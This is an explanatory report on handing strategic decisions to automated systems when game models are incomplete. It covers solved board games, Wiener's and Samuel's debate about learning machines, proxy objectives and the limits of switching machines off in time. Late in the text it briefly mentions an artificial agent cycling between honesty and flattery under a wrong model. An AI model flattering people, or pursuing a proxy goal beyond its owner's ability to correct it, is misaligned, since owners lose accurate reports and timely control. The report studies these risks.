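# Delegating strategic decisions to automated systems when the game-theoretic model is incomplete

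## What would a complete model of a contest contain?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions whose results depend on what other people, whether opponents or partners, decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first full treatment in 1944, and within ten years military analysts were applying it to battles. It is the natural starting point for studying strategic decisions, which are decisions of this kind that also shape later choices. Examples include where to send a convoy when a raider is at sea and whether to cut the fare on a route that a rival airline also flies. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is not strategic, because carrying one does not affect whether it rains.

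States and companies now use software to help make strategic decisions, and sometimes let it make them. This report calls the software the "delegate" and the person, company or state it decides for the "owner" (economists write "principal"). How far an owner can trust a delegate depends in large part on how well anyone can describe the contest. Chess and checkers can be described exactly, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that they had no complete theory, and that war and business competition had none either.

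### Players, moves, knowledge and payoffs

A game model describes a contest by its players, their possible moves, what each player knows, and the payoffs of every outcome. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. In tic-tac-toe, two players take turns marking an empty square, both see the whole board, and the payoffs are 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Cantwell (2003), a US Army officer, compares this to the pot in poker in the monograph *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*. A strategy is a full plan that gives a player's move for every position that could arise.

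A complete theory, in Wiener's phrase, is a solution that gives the best play from every position. Anyone with patience can work one out for tic-tac-toe. The method starts from the finished boards, whose results are known, and works backwards one move at a time, marking each position with the best result that the player to move can reach, until the empty board has a value too. This takes little work because there are at most 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with crosses, noughts and blanks. The game is a draw if neither side errs, and a player who follows the solution never loses. Never losing is an example of a guarantee, which is the least a strategy earns on average against any opponent the model allows.

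In tic-tac-toe, both players see every move. In many other contests, each side must move without seeing what the other has done, and a fixed plan can then be a weakness. In an invented example, twelve merchant ships can sail by a northern or a southern route, and a raider can wait on only one of them. If the raider meets the ships on the northern route, it sinks four, because that route has sheltered harbours. On the open southern route, it sinks all twelve. The table gives the number of ships that arrive, and the raider's payoffs are the negatives of these numbers.

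| | Raider waits north | Raider waits south |
|---|---|---|
| **Convoy sails north** | 8 | 12 |
| **Convoy sails south** | 12 | 0 |

An owner who always sends the convoy north can count on 8 ships, and one who always sends it south can count on none. A mixed strategy, which picks a move at random with fixed probabilities, can do better. If the owner sails north three times in four, the average is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 12 = 9 ships when the raider waits in the north and ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 0 = 9 when it waits in the south. The raider can hold the convoy to an average of 9 by waiting in the north three times in four. When both sides play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so their strategies form an equilibrium. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Game Theory*, each player in an equilibrium does the best he can given his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct.

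Guaranteeing 9 is a cautious choice. If the raider's captain waits in the south out of habit, a convoy that always sails north delivers all twelve ships, but only 8 if he changes his habit. Military commanders face the same choice, and US doctrine told them to pick the course with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was capable of doing. Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, showed how close this was to von Neumann's reasoning and called the doctrine conservative.

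### Known rules, no known solution

Beating an opponent, even a good one, is weak evidence that a program has a theory of the game. Checkers has simple rules, but in 1960 nobody had a complete theory of it. Many people soon came to believe that a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM had solved it. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey had no tournament record to justify that description, and he turned a drawn position into a losing one with an elementary blunder. The program then blundered too, but Nealey missed the draw. Four years later it lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. The belief persisted, and in 1992 an official of Canada's research council, explaining why a grant for checkers research had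 failed, asked whether Samuel hadn't already solved the game thirty years before.

Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides in checkers leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to list, so they worked backward from the end of the game, as in tic-tac-toe, and forward from the opening. Working backward, they computed the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, some 39 trillion of them. They then needed to search forward only for lines of play that led into this database, and they skipped any branch that could not change the answer. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Computers had been running calculations for the proof almost continuously since 1989.

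The result is an explicit strategy that never loses, with either colour, against anyone. It is not quite a complete theory, because it gives correct play from the start of the game but not from every position. Researchers call this a weak solution. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof does not necessarily show how to win. Even a strong solution, which covers every position, can be a poor guide against ordinary players. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes this problem in another old board game, where many drawn positions are one small mistake away from a loss for one side, and the labels "win", "draw" and "loss" alone do not show a program which drawn positions to aim for.

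*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported a computer proof that Othello is also a draw with perfect play. Chess remains unsolved. A best strategy exists, because the backward method would in principle find it, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, too many to work through. Chess programs beat every human player without having computed that strategy.

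### Five gaps in a model

Board games lack a complete theory only because solving them would take too much computing. War and business have that problem and four others, and it helps to treat the five separately because their remedies differ.

The first difficulty is computational. A commander who must assign each of twenty interceptors to one of twenty incoming missiles has 20²⁰ possible assignments, about 10²⁶, before counting the attacker's replies. A bidder in an auction of fifty radio licences can choose among more than 10¹⁵ packages, even though the rules are published. With this many options, the delegate will usually be working with an approximation, though a large contest can sometimes be solved, as checkers was, by searching a tiny fraction of its positions.

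Facts about opponents may also be uncertain. A firm that bids for a contract seldom knows what the work would cost its rival. In war, a country may not know its enemy's purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) studied two nuclear powers that each have to estimate the chance that the other "really" prefers to attack, meaning that it would attack even if it feared nothing. In both cases, the uncertain party can list the possibilities (the rival's costs are high, or they are low) and give each a probability. Game theorists call this incomplete information. The term covers only uncertainty over possibilities that the players can already list, so it leaves out other things a model might lack.

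A model can leave out a move or a player altogether. A maker of compact cameras might describe every rival camera maker in detail and never think of the companies that make telephones. This is called unawareness, and nobody can assign a probability to a possibility that has not occurred to them. Unawareness can make a guarantee fail. The mixed strategy's guarantee of 9 ships was calculated correctly, but only for the opponents in the table above. Suppose a second raider, absent from that table, is at sea, so that one waits on each route. The mixed strategy now delivers ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 0 = 6 ships on average, while always sailing north, which looked inferior, delivers 8.

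A contest can also have several equilibria. This does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, because every equilibrium gives the same payoff. But Schelling argued that pure conflict is a special case, found in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else, because opponents nearly always share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. His example of surprise attack gives each side 1 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so there is one equilibrium where both hold back and another where both attack. Two business partners who could each run off with the joint assets, and who suspect each other, face the same payoffs.

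Both outcomes are equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other. Schelling had to assume that players who both see that joint restraint is best for both will choose it. He admitted that this assumption is questionable when restraint is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. He also calculated how likely accidental or irrational attacks can be before restraint stops being the better choice. In his example, if each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking when it means to hold back, restraint is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking is worth 0.4. If that chance is 0.8, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 0.5. A delegate with the right payoffs and unlimited computing power would therefore still need a forecast of what the other side expects, which the payoff table doesn't contain.

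Finally, the payoffs may not match what the owner wants. Wiener gave one example from war and one from business: a machine trained on war games that wins on points but sacrifices national survival, and a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. A measurable goal that stands in for everything the owner wants is called a proxy objective, and owners can hardly avoid giving one to a delegate. Cantwell found that fifty years after Haywood's article the US Army still had no doctrinal method for putting a number on the "military worth" of an engagement. He proposed a ten-step method that relies on the commander's own understanding of the situation. That understanding is a sensible source for the numbers, but they are still judgments, and solving the table does not make them more accurate.

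Hindsight may not close most of these gaps, as one much-analysed case suggests. In early 1943 a Japanese fleet was to carry an invasion force from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea. The Americans knew from radio intercepts where it would start, where it was going and when, and had to decide whether to concentrate their search planes north or south of the island of New Britain (Bainbridge 2016, *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*). *Review of Strategic Situations*, a set of teaching examples, lists this as a two-by-two game with an equilibrium in which neither side needs to randomise. Haywood's paper made cases of this kind famous, but according to *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, a 1990 follow-up, facts that came out long after he published bear on the core of his analysis. If analysts can misdescribe a single decision in a finished battle, a delegate's model of a contest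 still under way deserves less confidence than its precise numbers might suggest.

### How much the owner hands over

Owners can delegate to different degrees. An advisory delegate ranks routes or prices, and a person picks one. A delegate with limited authority acts on its own within bounds the owner set beforehand. For example, a pricing program may move prices between a floor and a ceiling, and an air-defence system may fire at missiles but not at aircraft. At the highest degree, the delegate chooses and acts without review, and people learn of the decision from its effects. The same program can be used at any of these degrees, so its capability does not determine how much authority the owner should give it.

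Some limits protect against the five gaps better than others. A ban on a particular move helps only if somebody thought of the move, and a move missing from the model will probably be missing from the list of bans too. A cap on total spending, or on the number of weapons released, works even if nobody foresaw the cause of the trouble.

Whether delegation is safe depends on how large the losses are and whether they can be undone, as well as on how often the delegate wins. A checkers program that loses can play again. In the convoy game, the mixed strategy brings in 9 ships on average against a raider who also plays his equilibrium strategy, but in one voyage in sixteen the convoy and the raider both go south and all twelve ships are sunk. Sailing north every time never loses more than four. A country that sends convoys every week and can build new ships should probably accept the occasional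 loss of a whole convoy in exchange for the higher guaranteed average, but a country whose last grain is in those twelve ships should not. A delegate that counts only average arrivals would recommend the mixed strategy to both.

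## What did Norbert Wiener argue, and how was he answered?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could aim ahead of them, and afterwards he refused to do further military research. He said that war and business competition have no complete theory in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. He had been working towards the argument since 1948 and kept adding to it until shortly before his death.

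### Imperfect players and a machine that governs

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) disputed the belief, common among Americans, that free competition leads to stable prices and the common good when buyers and sellers each look after their own interests. He argued that a market is a game and that game theory doesn't predict this stability. The theory often recommends a definite line of play for two players, but usually not for three or more, because they form coalitions that break up. Suppose three dealers can divide $100 among themselves by majority vote. Whatever division two of them agree on, the third can offer one of them more. If the two agree to take $50 each, the third can offer one of them $60 and keep $40, and the dealer who now gets nothing can make a better offer in turn.

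Wiener then criticized von Neumann's picture of players as perfectly intelligent and perfectly ruthless, calling it "an abstraction and a perversion of the facts". He argued that most people are shrewd about some things and gullible about others, and that advertisers and political parties benefit from studying how gullible people behave. It is therefore worth learning an opponent's habits. But Wiener doubted that anyone could learn much about a whole society, because the runs of data are short and observers disturb what they observe. A study of the stock market, for example, is likely to upset the market.

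A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, took these ideas further in his review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948, which Wiener quoted at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner* (governing machine) that would collect data on things like production and markets, work out how events would probably develop, and find the most favourable decision. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every contest and could leave any opponent a choice between immediate ruin and planned cooperation.

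Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon. He wrote that human affairs are games with incompletely defined rules, and that the rules change as people react to the results. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the American election the month before. He could see only two ways to make the game stable enough to predict, and both make the model accurate by simplifying the players' behavior. Either most of the players stay ignorant while a skilled player exploits them, or they agree to refer their decisions to a privileged few.

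Wiener thought the machine far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that a group of people would use it to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He also considered an army, a government bureau or a corporation to be a machine if it used its members as cogs. He thought such an organization, like a computer, would give wrong answers to anyone who asked it the wrong questions. If he was right, replacing a computer with people who carry out the same steps does not by itself remove the danger.

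### The steps of the 1960 argument

Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories suggested that his proposed chess-playing machine might be a first step towards a machine that evaluates military situations and finds the best move. Wiener warned his readers to take this seriously. Ten years later, he explained step by step in *Science* why the prospect worried him.

Wiener began with a gap in game theory. Von Neumann's method assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. Wiener saw no reason to think this was the best policy against an opponent with the same limitations as the player, even if someone could carry it out in checkers. Good chess players, for example, use what they know of an opponent's habits.

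Wiener used Napoleon and Nelson as examples of commanders who acted on what they knew about their opponents. Napoleon, fighting the Austrians in Italy, knew that their general Wurmser was rigid. Nelson could be bold at sea because he knew that the continental navies had far less experience than the British. In a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener wrote that a more cautious Nelson might still have won in the long run, but not quickly and decisively enough to set up the blockade that eventually brought Napoleon down.

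However, two winners are a biased sample. In 1812 Napoleon wrongly expected the tsar to make peace once Moscow had fallen. A commander who exploits an opponent's limits gives up the protection of cautious play, and does well only if he has judged those limits correctly. In the convoy game, an owner who is sure that the raider always waits in the north will send every ship south, and will lose all twelve if he has misjudged the captain.

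To play in Nelson's way, a machine needs a record of past games. The machines Wiener had in mind score a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board, each with its own weight. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener gave the weights 9, 4 and 4 as an illustration. The machine periodically stops playing and uses its record to work out whether other weights, say 10, 3 and 2, would have picked out the winning positions better. An opponent who finds a trick that beats a machine with fixed weights can use it indefinitely, but the trick eventually stops working if the machine revises its weights. Wiener saw a similar advantage in a mongoose fighting a cobra. The cobra makes each strike separately, while the mongoose times its feints by the cobra's earlier strikes, until it can bite when the snake is fully extended.

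The record also has to be relevant. Wiener pointed out that as chess theory develops, older games lose their value as evidence, so someone must judge how much of the past record still counts. For nuclear weapons, none of the past record counts. Gathering enough real experience to train a machine would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons were changing so fast that the earliest data would be out of date before the rest was collected. The planners would have to train the machine on a war game instead, much as armies already trained their staff officers.

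Someone has to write the rule that decides who wins a war game. Wiener concluded that if this rule does not match what the country really wants, the machine is likely to win "a nominal victory on points" in a war that the country does not survive.

In 1964 Wiener gave reasons to expect a bad rule for scoring nuclear war. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so there were no experts on it, and estimates of the hunger and disease that would follow were conjecture. Those who conjectured the least damage could present themselves as patriots. High estimates implied that armies and navies had lost much of their purpose and that missile companies would lose an ideal market. If these pressures were as strong as he believed, errors in the scoring would, on balance, make a nuclear war look easier to win than it is.

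This holds up well as a conditional argument, but Wiener had no evidence that any government meant to hand the decision to a learning machine. In 1960 he thought it "quite in the cards", and in 1964 he said only that he knew nothing to contradict the assumption that the American or Soviet government was toying with the idea. Readers who thought the generals were too sensible to do this could accept every step of his argument and still not be alarmed.

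### Why the owner finds out too late

The *Science* article's business example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, does not require that assumption. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

An owner who is free to switch a machine off may still lack the information that would make him do so. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position his body is in. In the 1961 chapter, Wiener used the point against people who said learning machines could bring no new danger because we can always turn them off. To turn a machine off in time, we have to know when to do it. Building the machine does not guarantee that knowledge, as a checkers program that beats its own programmer shows.

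Speed makes this worse because a machine can process data faster than any person can follow. Its operator may then be unable to intervene in time, like a driver who reacts too slowly to stop the car before it hits a wall. Wiener wrote that when the action is both fast and irrevocable, the owner must make sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one he really desires and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

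The bottle factory is slow, however, taking months to fill a warehouse. The owner reacts too late because losses pile up faster than he learns of them, which can happen at any speed. A business can therefore sometimes solve the problem easily. A weekly stock count would have saved this owner, but nobody can assess the results of a missile launch and then decide whether to go on.

### Samuel's reply

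Wiener's main evidence that machines can surpass their designers was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, but Samuel did not accept the conclusion. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine play (Wiener put the figure at 10 to 20). He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but did not tell it how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

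Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in, apart from malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Wiener had already rejected the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, describing it at the start of his article as a common excuse for ignoring the dangers.

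In 1964 Wiener returned to the point without mentioning Samuel's letter. He granted that in one sense the designer had built all of the machine's intelligence into it, but argued that the designer need not have foreseen all of its habits. A designer who had foreseen them should have beaten the machine easily, yet Samuel's program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period. Wiener added that Samuel was no checkers expert and that, with some more instruction and practice, he was able to win again.

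A designer who cannot beat a program may still have foreseen how it would play. Somebody who programs the full solution of tic-tac-toe, for example, foresees everything the program will do and still never beats it. But Samuel's checkers program made mistakes, and a designer who knew all of them in advance could have steered the game towards one. Samuel's defeats therefore suggest that he had not foreseen how it would play.

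Samuel could be right about his checkers program's purposes without having foreseen its play, because he had put in the goal himself. His 1959 paper explains that the programmer has to tell the machine that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. If the programmer reverses the sign of that one term, Samuel wrote, the program plays "give-away" checkers, and learning only makes it better at the give-away game. The machine adds no purpose of its own, but if its owner puts in the wrong purpose, it will pursue that purpose with growing skill and by moves the owner did not foresee. Samuel's experiment supports this part of Wiener's case better than the sorcerers and genies Wiener liked to use as illustrations.

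Samuel also described a fault that was harder to see. A player with two kings against one can win from almost any position. If a program has stored all these positions as wins, every move leads to a position scored as a win, and the program has no basis for choosing the move that finishes the game. Several early attempts at learning failed because they did not handle this properly. Samuel fixed it by shrinking each score slightly for every move of delay, so that the program favored quick wins and slow defeats. The original scoring correctly identified the winner but omitted the preference for finishing the game, which any human player would have taken for granted. Samuel could find this omission by watching the program play, because losing a game did no harm.

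Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute twenty years later, in comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani on a 1952 paper by Wiener. He praised the early paper as level-headed and agreed with its conclusion that machines threaten people only as embodiments of human stupidity. He described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession" and thought his fears "largely unjustified", because computers had contributed so much to human progress. Computers did have a good record by 1981, but Samuel's examples came mainly from information processing, and the automatic factory was still to come. That record is little evidence about the danger Wiener had warned against, a learning machine with authority over a war. Samuel also objected to blaming the computer for man's failings. Wiener had said much the same in 1950, when he wrote that the danger to society comes from what man makes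 of the machine, so the two men were closer on blame than Samuel's tone suggests.

### Criteria, safeguards and critics

If the programmer must supply the goal, he has to be able to state it. Wiener held that a game-playing machine can take over any function whose performance is "subject to a clear-cut, objective criterion of merit". Checkers qualifies because players always know whether they have won, even if they are unsure how to win. His opposite example was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves, the arches are soldiers who wander about the field, and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Winning has no meaning in that game, so no machine could learn to win it.

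Wiener used the same croquet game to describe the economy, whose rules he thought underwent important revisions about every ten years. The comparison treats an unclear goal and outdated data as one problem, though they call for different remedies. A steel company usually has a fairly clear goal, profit, but the meaning of its past data changes. Wiener's example was that the first aluminium skyscraper would affect all future demand for structural steel. An automated system that plans steel production from old sales figures may therefore have exactly the right goal and still go wrong. Newer data might help it, but a more careful statement of the goal will not.

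One of the safeguards Wiener considered was the failsafe device, which ensures that equipment breaks down harmlessly. A failing pump, for example, should empty itself of water rather than explode under pressure. He thought such devices useful against a danger that somebody understands, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. This is somewhat too harsh, since a cap on the stock of bottles would have protected the factory owner whatever the reason they stopped selling. But the owner could set such a cap only if he knew that bottles were what might ruin him. Wiener thought that only a very careful study of society would reveal remote dangers to the whole human race in time, and he called failsafe devices perhaps necessary but certainly not sufficient.

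Wiener was more hopeful about human critics. He argued that no one could write down rules for a good translation, so a translating machine needs an expert translator to teach it by correcting its work, as a schoolteacher corrects exercises. The expert should step in before the text is finished. The machine can offer many grammatical versions of each sentence, and the expert can choose the one that fits the sense. In medicine, likewise, a machine can pick out facts that bear on a diagnosis and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. A critic who steps in early catches errors before anyone acts on them, and his choices give the machine a criterion that nobody could have written out in advance.

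The proposal depends on competent critics. Wiener saw this, and closed his discussion of critics with the reminder that "in the game of atomic warfare, there are no experts". An officer who reviews a machine's advice on a nuclear exchange may have trained on the same war games as the machine, and would then be likely to share its mistakes.

The human critic must also be willing to question the machine. Wiener suspected that some people admire machines because a machine can relieve them of responsibility for a dangerous decision. He compared them to shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat first, and to firing squads in which some of the rifles hold blanks. He admitted that this motive is hard to establish in any particular case, and he offered no evidence of how common it is. If it is common, human criticism is a weaker safeguard, because people who welcome the machine as an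 excuse have little reason to question its advice.

### When does a missing theory make delegation dangerous?

Samuel's checkers program played a game that had no complete theory, and it put nobody in danger. The program had to learn from experience because there was no solution to look up, but the missing theory did not make delegating to it unsafe. A complete theory would not have guaranteed safety either, because a perfect solution to a game with the wrong payoffs still produces the wrong result. Wiener's examples suggest that the danger comes from four other conditions: the contest has no clear criterion of success, the machine has no relevant experience, the loss is irreversible, and the action is too fast to correct. The table compares the checkers program with four other cases that he discussed.

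| | Criterion of success | Relevant experience | Can the owner repair a loss? | Can the owner correct it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkers program** | Clear | Many games | Yes | Yes |
| **Translation with a critic** | Only an expert's judgment | Many texts | Usually | Yes |
| **Anti-aircraft aiming** | Clear | Records of many flights | No | No |
| **Bottle factory** | Clear but wrong | Past sales | Not after bankruptcy | Only if he checks the stock |
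| **Nuclear war** | In dispute | None | No | Hardly |

Anti-aircraft aiming, which Wiener himself had worked on, is the most instructive case. Delegating it is reasonable even though no complete theory describes how the enemy pilot dodges, and nobody can call back a shell or aim as quickly as the machine. The criterion is simply to keep the average error of the machine's predictions small, and the machine can learn from the records of many past flights. It also decides only where to aim. Whether to fire is a separate decision with a much less obvious criterion.

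Translation has the opposite strengths. Nobody can state the criterion for a good translation, but an expert can check the text before anyone uses it. Speed and irreversibility seem to do serious harm only in combination, because an owner can stop a slow disaster partway and repair the damage from a fast but reversible one. Even the combination matters only if the machine is likely to be wrong, as it is when it has a bad criterion or no relevant experience. Delegation is therefore most dangerous where the owner has reason to expect an error and no way to recover from it. Nuclear war meets both conditions, and so did the bottle factory, though only because its owner did not check the warehouse.

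The test is rough. A criterion can be clear and still wrong, as in the factory, and the owner may not discover this until he has lost a great deal. Experience can seem relevant until an opponent does something new. Wiener gave no way to measure how good a criterion is or how relevant the experience is. His argument alone does not settle whether to delegate in a contest like a price war, where data are plentiful and a company can lose heavily without going out of business.

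Better machines would improve some of the four conditions more than others. A program can now gain experience by playing millions of games against itself, which largely makes up for a missing theory in games whose rules are known. But self-play cannot determine what the owner ought to want or undo the destruction of a city. A faster machine also leaves him less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

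## What can game theory promise when the model leaves something out?

Most of what game theory can guarantee about finite games comes from two theorems. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each side in a two-player zero-sum game has a strategy, possibly a mixed one, that guarantees it a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game, with any payoffs and any number of players, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash's theorem covers many more games but guarantees each player less, because outside two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy may not protect a player whose opponents play something else. Both theorems assume that the model is complete. A model with the right payoffs can still be incomplete in the four other ways, some of which weaken these guarantees more than others.

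### Solutions out of reach

Ordinary optimisation software can quickly find von Neumann's strategy for a zero-sum payoff table. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding Nash's equilibria in general, and there probably isn't one. The evidence is a proof by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that the four-player problem is complete for a class of problems called PPAD. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore give a fast method for every other problem in the class, and nobody has found fast methods for all of them.

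Two teams soon extended the proof to three players, as *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) recounts, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two. Accepting an approximate equilibrium does not help much because, according to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), the problem stays just as hard if the permitted error must shrink in step with the table's growth.

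The results showing that Nash equilibria are hard to compute concern the worst case and rest on a widely believed but unproved assumption. Small games, such as a price war with three possible prices on each side, are still easy to solve. But the results weaken the common expectation that large organisations will reach an equilibrium because one exists. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues that anyone who thinks Nash's theorem matters to debates about free markets should think the hardness result matters too.

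A game can even have a winning strategy that no program could carry out, however long it ran. Michael Rabin constructed one in 1957, and Suppes (1958) summarised it in a review. The first player names a whole number i, the second sees it and names j, and the first then names k. A fixed, computable rule turns k into another number, and the first player wins if that number equals i + j. The second player wins by making i + j a number that the rule never produces. Rabin chose a rule that leaves out infinitely many numbers, so a winning j always exists, but no program can list infinitely many of the omitted numbers. A program that always found a winning j would produce such a list as i grew, so no such program exists. Rabin also showed that if the second player uses the same program repeatedly, the first can find a way to beat it after finitely many games.

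Rabin's game has infinitely many positions, so it does not describe any real war. In finite games, a delegate can have a guarantee without an exact solution. If a two-player zero-sum game is small enough, an analyst can compute the opponent's best reply to the strategy the delegate will use and measure how far the result falls below the value of the game. This shortfall is called the strategy's exploitability.

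The owner of an automated system may have to simplify a large game to make the computation manageable, but this makes the model less complete. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) used a simplified version with about 6.45 × 10⁹ states that treated certain hands as the same. A strategy that nobody can exploit in the simplified game may still be exploitable in the real one.

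### Opponents of unknown type

Suppose a firm has to decide whether to enter a rival's market without knowing whether the rival is soft or tough. If the firm enters, it gains 6 against a soft rival, which will give way, and loses 4 against a tough one, which will fight. Staying out gives 0. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi showed how to make this uncertainty part of the game. Chance first draws the rival's type from fixed probabilities, which game theorists call the common prior. Both players know these probabilities, but only the rival sees the draw. The result is an ordinary game with one hidden move, and Nash's theorem applies to it.

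If 70 percent of rivals are soft, entering is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 on average. If the true share is 30 percent, it is worth −1. The break-even share is 40 percent. The arithmetic is correct for either share, but it does not show which one is true. The firm and a rival may also have different priors. A rival who thinks the firm expects toughness will not prepare for an entry, and may respond in a way the firm's model does not predict.

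Experience corrects some wrong priors but not others. A firm that wrongly puts the soft share at 70 percent enters, loses money and revises its estimate, while one that wrongly puts it at 30 percent stays out and never meets the rivals who would prove it wrong. Game theorists call this kind of stable pattern a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts them. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), extends the idea to players who suspect that none of their models is right. Better feedback about opponents' play shrinks the set of patterns that can persist in this way, but greater aversion to uncertainty has no consistent effect on it. That is a reason for an owner to pay for better observation before making a delegate more averse to uncertainty.

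A delegate can also go wrong despite having plenty of data if the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. In the convoy game, suppose the delegate assumes that the raider waits in the north some fixed fraction of the time and estimates that fraction from recent voyages, but the raider actually goes wherever the convoys have lately been going. While the convoys sail north, the raider is there too, 8 ships arrive each time, and the delegate calculates that 12 would arrive by the empty southern route. It switches to the south, but the raider soon follows and sinks every ship. The north now looks empty, so the delegate switches back. If it spends equal time on each route, an average of 4 ships arrive per voyage, excluding the voyages just after each switch, before the raider has followed. That is less than half of the guaranteed 9. More data of the same kind won't help, because the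 delegate's model doesn't allow for a raider who reacts.

In 2016, Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium to study agents that learn with wrong models. In this equilibrium, each player considers only wrong models, uses the one that best fits the data the players' actions produce, and acts optimally according to it. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) uses the concept to study when wrong models survive competition with better ones. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, apply it to one agent making an endless series of decisions, and *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) applies it to networks of players.

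*Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an artificial agent that chooses between honesty and flattery. With a correct model, exactly one of the two is stable for almost any rewards, but with a wrong model, both or neither can be stable. When neither is stable, the agent can switch back and forth between them in a cycle like the convoy's.

### Moves that nobody listed

The methods described so far need a complete list of what might happen. So does the usual foundation for decisions under uncertainty, a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The theorem assumes an exhaustive set of states of the world, and shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if they had a single set of probabilities for those states. Savage distinguished the small world that a person has spelled out from the grand world, which nobody has spelled out. A guarantee covers only the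 small world, as a zero-sum example shows. The owner can Press or Hold, and the model gives the opponent two moves, X and Y. The table shows the owner's payoffs for these moves and for a third, Z, that nobody thought of.

| | X | Y | Z (not in the model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Press** | 4 | 2 | −20 |
| **Hold** | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In the model, the owner's best strategy is to choose Press or Hold with equal probability, which earns 2.5 on average against X and against Y. If the opponent plays Z, the same mix averages −10. In the full game, the owner's best strategy is to choose Hold every time, which guarantees 0, because the opponent can exploit any chance of Press by playing Z. The guarantee fails for the same reason as it did when a second raider joined the convoy game. The mix still delivered some ships there, whereas here it includes Press, which the owner should never play in the full game.

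In the late 1970s Peter Bennett proposed describing such contests as hypergames, in which each side has its own version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors in which one player does not know about scissors. Paper never loses in that player's version, so it looks safe, but an opponent who knows about scissors can beat it every time. Bennett and Malcolm Dando analysed the fall of France in 1940 as a hypergame in which the French version left out a main German attack through the Ardennes.

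Bennett's method was originally for analysing conflicts after the event, which limits its use for planning. A historian can write down both sides' versions of the 1940 campaign, but a French planner who could have done so would already have known what the method was meant to show. Wrong versions can also last a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) notes that if each side happens to do what the other expects, neither has a reason to revise its picture, even when both pictures are wrong. A delegate's long run of good results may therefore mean only that the opponent has not yet used a move that the model leaves out.

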